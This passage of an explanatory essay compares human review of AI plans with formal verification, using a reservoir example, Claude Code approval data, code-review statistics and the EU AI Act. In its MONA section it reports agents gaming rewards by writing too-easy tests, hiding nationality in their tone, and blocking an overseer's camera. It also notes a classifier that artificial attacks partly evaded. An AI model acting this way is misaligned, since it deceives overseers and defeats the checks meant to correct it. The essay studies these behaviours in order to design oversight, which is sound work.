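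Newer evidence comes from AI agents that write and run code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so even careful users would be expected to approve most requests. To test how carefully people review them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

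An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was replacing the requests with the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to look dangerous.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, a far higher rate than for requests to run a single command. Reviewing these plans is closer to the plan review discussed here, and the higher rate suggests that people pay more attention to one plan than to a long series of requests. They probably reject many plans because they want the work done differently rather than because the plans are dangerous. The veto is useful for that too, but the 39% figure doesn't show how many harmful plans users catch.

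Code review shows what happens when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

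| Share of pull requests with… | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times the old total, so the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. Reviewers weren't doing less, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one.

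The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so perhaps the missing reviews hadn't been catching much. The researchers are more cautious, since reversals don't capture every defect or show whether code will be hard to maintain. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see different results. The finding may also not apply to plans that could cause a flood, which can't be reversed the way a software change can.

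### A veto that nobody can use

A veto may exist in name only if the plan is too complex for the reviewer to follow. Suppose the engineer receives a certificate and a neural network with millions of parameters that will set the dam's releases. If she follows the certificate, her veto adds nothing. If she rejects 2% of such plans because something feels wrong, and that feeling is unrelated to their actual problems, she stops 2% of the bad plans and 2% of the good ones.

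Green argues that this kind of oversight can do harm by making people comfortable with a flawed system and shifting the blame to whoever operates it. Detroit police once arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief called their investigative work "sloppy", though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system should be held responsible.

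An engineer who has to sign off on a neural network every week could end up in the same position as those officers. Removing her nominal veto would at least make clear that the people who approved the model and the specification are responsible. Green's remedy also resembles the reasoning behind guaranteed safe AI. If an algorithm ignores something important, he would change the algorithm or stop using it rather than ask people to correct its decisions one at a time. But somebody first has to notice the omission, and a reviewer's objection is one way to discover it.

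### Two hundred good plans for four bad ones

A simple calculation shows what a working veto might cost. Suppose that 10,000 plans meet the specification, and that 10 of them are objectionable for reasons the specification doesn't list. Reviewers catch 40% of the objectionable plans and wrongly reject 2% of the others:

- Bad plans stopped: 10 × 0.40 = 4
- Bad plans that go ahead: 6
- Good plans rejected: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

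Of the 204 plans the reviewers rejected, 200 were good and only 4, or about 2%, were bad. Anyone seeing this record would be tempted to tell the reviewers to be less strict, but they would then probably catch even fewer bad plans.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm that a bad plan would do, V the value lost when reviewers reject a good plan, and C the cost of reviewing one plan. The veto is worth having if:

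4H > 200V + 10,000C

If review costs nothing, the veto is worthwhile only if a bad plan does at least 50 times as much harm as a good plan does good. Suppose instead that each wrongly rejected plan costs £1,000 and each review costs £50. The wrong rejections then cost £200,000 and the reviews £500,000, so the veto pays for itself only if a bad plan does more than £175,000 of harm. Flooding an empty campsite might do less harm than that, but most people would consider a death far worse.

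A wrong rejection may do little harm, because the planner can usually submit another plan. People then lose only the difference between the best plan and the next best, plus some time. In this example, the reviewers' time is a greater loss than the rejected plans.

The result depends heavily on how many plans are objectionable and what share of them reviewers catch. The 13.6% and 5% in the next table are the figures for Anthropic's testers, but a flaw in a plan for a dam would probably be harder to spot than a dangerous command.

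| Objectionable plans among the 10,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Bad plans stopped | Good plans rejected | Good plans lost per bad plan stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 200 | 50 |
| 10 | 13.6% | 1.4 | 200 | 147 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 180 | 0.45 |

The last row shows what might happen if the planner has found a profitable gap in the specification, so that one in ten of the plans it submits uses the evening release. The reviewers seemed not to be worth their cost in the first row, but here they stop more than two bad plans for every good one they reject. It is therefore hard to decide in advance whether to keep a veto, because the people who wrote the specification don't know whether it has such a gap.

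It seems sensible to keep the veto for decisions that are rare, hard to undo and possible for reviewers to understand, such as a new policy for running the dam. A veto makes little sense for a controller that adjusts a power grid many times a second. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and if each adjustment does little harm by itself, stopping one would achieve almost nothing.

### Keeping part of the veto

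One option is to vote on a whole policy, as stakeholders would in davidad's 2022 design. Reading 10,000 plans for five minutes each takes more than 800 hours. In that time, a team could study a single policy, use the world model to answer questions about it, and explain it to the voters. But a majority can outvote the people a policy harms. If a few dozen campers object to the evening release and thousands of townspeople want cheaper electricity, the release will probably go ahead. Requiring a written answer to every serious objection before the vote would help the campers somewhat.

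People can also review only selected plans. Suppose a program picks out 500 of the 10,000 plans, including 8 of the 10 objectionable ones, and the reviewers catch 60% of those 8 because they have more time for each plan. They stop about 5 bad plans and wrongly reject about 10 good ones, a much better ratio than 4 to 200. The program might choose plans that would be hard to reverse or that differ from anything the operators have done before. The second criterion would flag the evening release, since the operators have always spread their releases over the day. But a program that compared only daily totals would miss it, so someone still has to decide what counts as different.

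Software companies already select which actions people review. In its new mode, Claude Code resumes asking the user for permission if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to track the code that people no longer look at.

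Reviewers may also do better if they think before they see the AI's answer. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to make a preliminary decision first. At the dam, before looking at the plan or the certificate, the engineer could list everyone who might be near the river that week.

An AI system could reject plans on informal grounds instead. The classifier in Claude Code does something similar when it compares an action with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier detected a mismatch when the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A similar system wouldn't get tired after 50 plans, and it could object to the evening release without a rule about campsites.

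If such a reviewer can only reject plans, its mistakes don't weaken the certificate. The worst it can do is block good plans or let through plans that the verifier would have passed anyway. However, a planner could search for plans that fool the reviewer. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks, the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements. The reviewer also can't be held accountable for its decisions, so people would still need to know who is responsible when it fails.

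### Letting a plan expire

A time limit lets people object after they have seen what a plan does. Dalrymple and colleagues mention time limits mainly as a way to make guarantees more reliable, but a limit also preserves some of the veto. Suppose the evening release is part of a policy that expires after a week, and the river floods the campsite on the first evening. The campers can complain that their tents were under water without understanding the policy or knowing any logic. When the week is over, the operators can refuse to renew the policy.

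A policy with a time limit ends unless someone renews it, rather than continuing until someone stops it. This matters only if someone actually decides whether to renew it. If the verifier renews the policy automatically, the campers' complaint has no effect, because the policy still meets the specification. If a manager has to click "renew" every week, they may soon do it as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands.

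davidad, whose 2022 design relied on time limits, was "pretty confident" that they could prevent lock-in, in which an AI system's choices bind people permanently. But he suggested that the period for the top-level policy might be several decades. It would have to be short enough to limit the harm from locking some things in and long enough for researchers to find a more ambitious solution to AI alignment. That policy would hand over detailed work to other policies with very short time limits. People would have many chances to object to the short-lived policies, but someone who voted against the top-level policy might wait decades for another chance.

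A time limit can also create a new gap in the specification. If a plan is judged only on this week, and electricity is expensive on Sunday, the planner may nearly empty the reservoir that evening and leave little water for next week, while still satisfying the specification. The specification therefore needs a rule about the state in which a plan leaves the world, such as a minimum water level on the last day. A time limit also doesn't help with harm that outlasts the plan, such as a drowning caused by the release.

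### Turning a rejection into a rule

A rejection is worth much more if it changes the specification. In the earlier calculation, reviewers caught 4 of the 10 objectionable plans and let 6 through. Suppose that all 10 use the evening release and arrive one after another. Once a reviewer has caught one, the approvers add a limit on how fast the river rises, and the verifier rejects the rest. The expected number of bad plans that go ahead is then:

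0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 1.5

So 1.5 bad plans go ahead instead of 6, although the reviewers are no better at spotting them. This assumes that the reviewers have an independent 40% chance of noticing the problem in each plan. If none of them has heard of the campsite, they will miss the problem all ten times, so there is good reason to include people who live near the river.

A reviewer's objection leads to a new rule only if the reviewer gives a reason, such as "It floods the campsite" rather than "I don't like it." The new rule may also need an addition to the world model. The original model uses only daily totals, so somebody has to add hourly flow and river height before the verifier can check how fast the river rises.

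Wrong rejections could also become rules. If the approvers turned all 204 rejections into rules, about 200 of those rules would forbid something harmless, and after a few years the planner might have hardly any useful plans left. Somebody has to check the reason for each rejection before changing the specification. Checking them is far less work than reading 10,000 plans, and each new rule can go through the same endorsement process as the original specification.

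### Who can object, and when?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI makes democratic oversight easier, because outside observers and regulators can audit and debate a specification. They point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind their claim that a system is safe enough, so regulators and the public can challenge those assumptions. Nobody can do this with a reviewer's unstated judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare certificates to the inspections that helped make nuclear treaties possible. Rivals who don't trust each other can both check a proof, but they can't check whether each other's reviewers were honest.

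This is a strong argument if the specification is public and people can understand it. But people have to object earlier, while the specification is under review. At a hearing about the reservoir's specification, a camper could ask why it mentions only the water level behind the dam. She probably won't be there, because a 10 m limit on a reservoir doesn't seem to concern campers. She finds out that it does when the river rises around her tent, after the rule has taken effect.

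Objecting afterwards isn't easy either. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Many similar laws let people ask for a human to review such a decision. Green notes that this leaves people who have already been harmed to do the objecting, and many of them don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. A public specification can spare them the need to object if someone represents their interests while it is being written.

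In her 2026 thesis, Ammann leaves open the question of which institutions could keep systems built with the new tools accountable and open to challenge. She worries that institutions might adopt the technology and lose the channels through which people now keep them broadly in line with human interests. One such channel is a clerk's refusal to carry out a cruel instruction. A verifier would approve that instruction if it met the specification.

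European law takes the opposite approach and keeps a person in a position to say no. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
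- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The overseer's power to override is an informal veto, because the law doesn't require them to point to a rule the system has broken. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't always apply in areas such as policing and border control.

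The duty doesn't apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering the part of the Act that includes Article 14. The deadline for other high-risk systems has moved to 2028.

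It's also unclear how much the duty will achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on AI providers and doesn't do enough to address how design and context cause automation bias. They also discuss how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. Green's evidence suggests that even people who know about automation bias still have it.

A system under guaranteed safe AI could probably comply with Article 14 if people added an override. A published model and specification would help overseers understand the system's limits, and a monitor with a trusted backup comes close to the legal meaning of halting in a safe state. A design that let nobody interfere after a plan passed the verifier would be hard to reconcile with the text.

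But an override can undermine the guarantee. Suppose the water is at 6 m and the AI system has a verified plan to release 1 m a day. An operator sees children playing in the river and keeps the gates shut for a day. This is a decent thing to do, but it has the same effect as the gates jamming for a day, and it raises the worst-case chance of an overflow above the 1% limit. The world model could include the possibility that an operator shuts the gates on any one day. The verifier would then reject the original plan, and the planner would have to release slightly more water on the other days to keep the risk within the limit even if the operator shut the gates.

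## Does verification avoid the capability cost of plans people can understand?

Verification can avoid the capability lost by allowing only plans people can follow, because a program can check a plan that nobody understands. But a verifier rejects every plan it can't prove safe, including some good ones, and somebody has to build the world model first. Whether these losses are larger than the one avoided depends on the task. Experiments on small problems suggest that keeping AI systems understandable sometimes reduces their capability a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Verification has succeeded most clearly in software, where its losses are probably smallest.

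### Two capability costs

Let V(plan) be what a plan is worth to people after they subtract any harm it does. The capability cost of a rule that allows only some plans is:

capability cost = V(best plan) − V(best allowed plan)

One such rule allows only plans that people can follow well enough to judge, and another allows only those that a verifier can certify. V has to include harm, because otherwise blocking a plan that makes money by flooding a campsite would count as a loss.

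Some plans that people can understand fail verification. If the reservoir begins the week at 8 m, anyone can understand a plan to release 1 m a day, but the verifier rejects it, even though the plan is good if storms really come on only 5% of days. Verification can also accept a plan that nobody understands, such as a neural network that sets the releases and comes with a proof.

Either cost can therefore be the larger one. Suppose an AI system has found only these four plans for the week.

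| Plan | Can people follow it? | Can the verifier certify it? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network A | No | No | £100,000 |
| Neural network B | No | Yes | £97,000 |
| 1 m a day | Yes | No | £90,000 |
| 3 m on the first day, then 1 m a day | Yes | Yes | £80,000 |

People lose £10,000 if they allow only plans they can follow, and £3,000 if they allow only certified plans. But if network B is a little larger and the verifier runs out of time before finishing the proof, the best certified plan is worth £80,000. Allowing only certified plans then loses them £20,000, twice as much as allowing only plans they can follow.

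### What chess does and doesn't show

The main argument that verification avoids the capability cost comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who argue that the rules of chess are much easier to write down than a policy that plays chess well. They make the same point about geometry, where Euclid's axioms are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. If people have to understand only the rules, an AI system can use strategies that nobody understands.

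Move 37 is a famous example of such a strategy. The AI system AlphaGo played it in a 2016 match of the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the move to show what people might lose by allowing only strategies they understand. A verifier that checked moves against the rules of Go would have passed it immediately.

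However, this verifier would also have passed every terrible legal move. To certify that a move doesn't lose the game, it would have to check every possible reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Go and chess have far too many of these sequences for any computer to check. But in a chess ending with only a few pieces left, a computer can check every sequence and prove that a move wins, even if no player can see why.

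People therefore need both a simple world model and a specification that a program can check without solving the whole game. Checking a limit on the water level in a reservoir is probably more like checking that a move is legal, while checking that a policy never damages the economy is more like proving that a move wins.

In some domains, though, a readable policy may be easier to make than a readable world model. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an alternative. Automated tools would extract a readable policy from a trained neural network, and people would then prove that this policy is safe, without a separate world model.

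Suppose a network trained to run the reservoir turns out to release 1 m a day, plus an extra metre the day after each storm. People could read this rule and use it instead of the network without losing any performance. But a network that runs a national power grid may do well because it responds to thousands of measurements at once, and a rule short enough to read would probably perform much worse.

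### Training an AI system to use only strategies people understand

Farquhar and colleagues tried to keep AI agents to strategies that an overseer understands. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers train an agent to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward, including rewards that come much later. The agent may therefore learn a long strategy that nobody foresaw. Under MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", the agent learns from a different sum:

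- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

The overseer approves an action by predicting how useful it will be, without seeing what actually happens. So an agent gains nothing from preparing a clever trick if the overseer can't see how the preparation would help.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and it earned high rewards even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

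In another, a model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as high as a model can without that information.

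Agents trained with MONA earned less training reward in both experiments but did better at what people wanted. In both cases, though, the strategy the overseer couldn't see through was a bad one. Neither task had an equivalent of Move 37, so the experiments don't show how much people lose when a good strategy is hard to understand. Farquhar and colleagues expect a real loss. They think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn Move 37, and they didn't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025.

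A third experiment comes closer to measuring the loss. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera's view and push in two blocks for a double reward. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent did the task less reliably. Letting it plan further ahead on its own restored its performance, but when it planned too far ahead, it went back to blocking the camera. An overseer who understands less therefore has to accept worse performance or more risk. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published difference between ordinary training and MONA, and began to test approval from a learned model instead of approval supplied by researchers.

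How much capability MONA gives up also depends on how much the overseer has to understand. In the strictest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task in their own way. In a looser version, they predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. This is easier because people can often judge plans they couldn't have made, and they could also hire a research team or use a prediction market to help. In the loosest version, they wait for the actual result, which turns MONA back into ordinary training. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision another model later made, the agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summary.

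### The price of a readable answer

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured a similar loss in school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a language model only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes than they did with the original model's solutions, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

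The researchers then trained the model to convince a much smaller model, which learned to check solutions. The large model had to write convincing solutions, some correct and some wrong. The small model learned to tell them apart, then the process repeated. By the end, people could judge the solutions meant to be correct just as well as the original model's, and the answers were more accurate. But they were less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%.

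These were grade-school problems, each with a correct solution that most adults could follow, so in principle making solutions readable doesn't require giving up any right answers. The loss of 20 percentage points came from a training method that failed to find those solutions, so it isn't a clear measure of how much capability is lost by requiring readable ones.

Kim and Lee's experiment supports this reading. They trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%. A model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the time, though Kim and Lee note that this may be partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The experiment used small models,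 and they didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

It is less clear that rewriting would help with plans. Explaining a mathematics problem in a new way need not change the answer. But rewriting a neural controller as rules that people can follow will change how much water it releases, unless the rules match the network in every situation. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this by leaving the controller unchanged and attaching a proof.

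The gap between reader and writer may matter too. Training worked when the checking model had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak model whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings, but they suspect that a checker can be too weak to check. If this is also true of people, allowing only plans they can follow will sacrifice more capability as AI systems get further ahead of them. A program that checks proofs doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to understand the plan.

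### What a cautious model rules out

How much people lose when a conservative model rejects safe plans depends on what the planner can do instead.

Suppose the planner for the reservoir that starts at 8 m may submit only fixed schedules. To pass, a schedule has to release at least 2 m more over the week than the rejected plan of 1 m a day. If it releases less, four storms would cause an overflow, and the chance of four or more could be 1.2%. Releasing 3 m on the first day and 1 m on every other day is enough, and it lowers the worst-case risk to 0.12%. If storms actually occur on only 5% of days, people have given up 2 m of water to guard against a risk that was already acceptable.

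A plan that responds to the weather can do much better. Suppose there was no storm the day before the week began, and the plan releases 1 m a day plus an extra metre on the day after each storm. A storm raises the water from 8 m to 9 m, and the next day's release brings it back to 8 m, or keeps it at 9 m if there is another storm. The water never goes above 9 m, so the plan passes whatever the chance of a storm. In a week without storms, it releases no more than the rejected plan did.

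How much performance is lost by using a cautious model therefore depends partly on how good the planner is. A more capable planner can find plans that are safe under every possibility the model allows and still do the job well. This is an advantage over plan review, where a more capable planner may lose more because more of its best plans are too complicated for people to follow. But no planner can help if the model allows a disaster whatever the plan does. For example, if the model allowed a storm to add 20 m of water in a day, the verifier would reject every plan.

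Shielding, a technique from reinforcement learning, is another way to use a controller that nobody understands. The controller can be as complicated as its developers like. It proposes actions, and a simple program called a shield replaces any action it can't show is safe. The reservoir's monitor worked in much the same way, letting the AI controller run only if the water was at 7 m or below that morning.

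Its drawback is that the top 3 m of the reservoir stay mostly empty. If the best policy before a dry summer would be to keep the water at 9 m, people lose 2 m of stored water because the backup takes a day to open the gates and a storm can add 2 m in that time. If engineers installed gates that open at once, the water could rise by at most 1 m before the backup began to lower it, so the monitor could let the controller keep the water at 9 m. People would recover the lost 2 m without learning anything more about how the controller works.

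Dalrymple and colleagues describe safety specifications as routine in automated controller design, such as limits on the chance that a robot collides with something and guarantees that a drone will stay within a safe region. They don't say how much worse these controllers perform than controllers without guarantees. People would need to know this to compare the performance lost through verification with the performance lost by requiring plans people can understand.

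### Finding the proof

A safe plan can also fail verification because nobody finds a proof. This is a particular worry with neural networks, although methods for checking them have improved quickly. Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that the best methods could verify about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022.

The number of neurons gives only a rough idea of what these methods can do. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, researchers typically verify facts about a network's inputs and outputs, such as "if the water is above 9 m, the network releases at least 2 m". On its own, this doesn't show where the water will be in a week, because each release changes the water level that the network responds to next. Kolly and Segerie noted that the kind of checking davidad's plan needed worked only in simple environments for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They weren't sure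 anyone could scale it up within a few years.

Ammann was still cautious in 2026. When a neural network controls a power grid, she writes, directly proving that the grid stays stable "may not be tractable". She therefore hopes AI systems will learn certificates like the Lyapunov functions engineers already use.

The reservoir rule shows how much work a good certificate can save. The certificate for it is the claim that the water ends every normal day at 8 m or below and every stormy day at 9 m or below. The verifier has to check only four cases:

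- Normal day after a normal day: 8 + 1 − 1 = 8 m
- Storm after a normal day: 8 + 2 − 1 = 9 m
- Normal day after a storm: 9 + 1 − 2 = 8 m
- Storm after a storm: 9 + 2 − 2 = 9 m

These cases show that if the claim is true on one day, it is true on the next, so it stays true for as long as the plan runs. The verifier doesn't have to check each of the 128 possible weeks or the billion possible months.

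The same certificate would work for a neural network if the verifier could show that the network always releases at least 1 m a day and at least 2 m on the day after a storm. Researchers are best at verifying facts of this kind, which concern only inputs and outputs. Nobody would have to understand how the network computes releases above those minimums.

However, the certificate works only for plans that are safe for this reason. Another network might first lower the water to 5 m and then release 1 m a day whatever the weather. This network would also be safe, because it would then take six storms in a week to cause an overflow, but it would fail the test of releasing 2 m after a storm. The verifier would need a different certificate, and if no person or AI system found one, people would have to give up a safe plan.

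### Can many systems share the cost?

Before anyone can verify a plan, people also have to pay for the world model, the specification and the tools. Kolly and Segerie listed a "high alignment tax" first among their criticisms of davidad's plan. They thought the leading AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and possibly longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. davidad agreed that building the world model would be one of the most significant scientific projects in history, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

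Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can spread most of the cost over many AI systems. Thorough testing costs about as much for each new system as it did for the last one, so developers are always tempted to skip some of it. But once people have good specifications and verification methods, they can probably check each new system for much less. If building the model and tools costs K, checking one system costs k, and N systems share the model, then:

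cost per system = K/N + k

Suppose a model of reservoirs and rivers costs £20 million, and checking a controller for one dam costs £100,000. If the first dam's budget has to cover the whole model, the total for that dam is £20.1 million. Splitting the cost of the model equally among 200 dams reduces the total to £200,000 per dam.

This is a good argument for dams, because they have a lot in common. But N counts only the systems that can use the same model, and a model of rivers doesn't help verify a hospital. Each dam also needs its own measurements, which are part of k. The proof checker and modelling tools are easier to share than the models.

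A reader of Kolly and Segerie's post raised a harder case, a factory that makes robots and was designed by an AI system far more capable than people. The reader asked how anyone could prove such a factory safe. They found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run one using davidad's approach, and saw this as roughly the least that AI systems would have to do to be useful. They also asked about household robots, software and physical products, and doubted that making a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the Large Hadron Collider.

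How serious this objection is depends on what people want to prove about the factory. They might want to prove that no machine will injure a worker. They could put fences around the machines, measure how fast each arm moves, and cut the power if anyone opens a gate. The machines could then be allowed to move in ways that nobody understands. Such a proof seems achievable, and many factories could share the same model of fences, arms and switches.

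But people would also want to know that the robots are safe after they leave the factory. Proving that would require a model of the homes where the robots will work, including stairs, children and pets. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a world model for household robots that would cover different home layouts, different tasks, and limits on how the robots behave, but they don't explain how to build it. The factory might also use materials or processes that its AI designer invented, and somebody would have to add these to the model before the verifier could pass any plan that used them. If the design changed every week, people would have to update the model every week too.

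Sharing the cost makes an expensive world model affordable, but it doesn't help if nobody knows how to model the domain at all. The verifier then can't certify any useful plan in that domain, so an organisation that allows only certified plans loses everything the AI system could have done there. If a competitor doesn't have the same rule, the organisation will be under pressure to drop it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have a reason to disregard any safety measure that costs a lot.

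The reader suggested building small prototypes early to test the hardest parts of the plan. Kolly and Segerie's roadmap had included such a prototype for the summer of 2023, a toy version of Super Mario with an infra-Bayesian world model, followed by a model of electricity grids. One of them later wrote that after about two years they knew of no public prototype, and that this was their biggest concern about recommending such plans to policymakers.

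Verification can be worthwhile even if the robot factory is too hard to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues list several easier goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. These don't need a model of society, and they would take away very little capability because hardly anyone has a good reason to do what they prevent.

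### What success in cybersecurity would show

Ammann's programme has begun with cybersecurity, which she calls an area of urgent need and "unusually strong potential". Verification can work there. In the DARPA programme she cites, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

The main obstacle has been the effort that proofs require. The seL4 team verified only about 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and the real figure could be much higher because, as Ammann says, proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. Philipp's verified security software suggests that AI can sharply reduce this work. If the programme's teams can do the same for software that millions of people use, they will have shown that large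 programs no longer have to be ruled out because no one can find a proof.

They will also have shown that people can safely use code that nobody has read, at least for the properties in the specification. The chess argument applies here because a short statement of what attackers must not be able to do can cover a program far too long to review.

But software avoids most of the other drawbacks. Engineers don't have to allow for a range of storm probabilities when they model what a program does, so a conservative model rejects fewer good programs. A verified program can often do the same job as the one it replaces, whereas a verified reservoir controller may have to store less water. Many programs also run on the same few kinds of processor, so engineers can reuse a model across programs more easily than across a dam and a robot factory.

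Ammann wants to expand the programme's work in what she calls scale and scope. Scale is how close a verified system gets to real use, and scope is what kinds of system people can model and verify. The cybersecurity projects mostly test scale. The robot factory tests scope, as would the power grids, medical devices and transport systems she hopes to reach later. She doesn't yet know how quickly the work will expand, or whether it will justify another call for applications in 2027.

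A simulated power grid would be a good place to compare how much capability is lost by requiring verification and by requiring plans people can understand. Researchers could train the best controller they can without restrictions, the best one they can certify, and the best one that grid operators can understand well enough to predict its actions. They could then test all three on the same year of demand, weather and breakdowns. Ammann expects mature tools for tasks such as balancing a grid to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so even a difference of a few percent between the controllers would matter.
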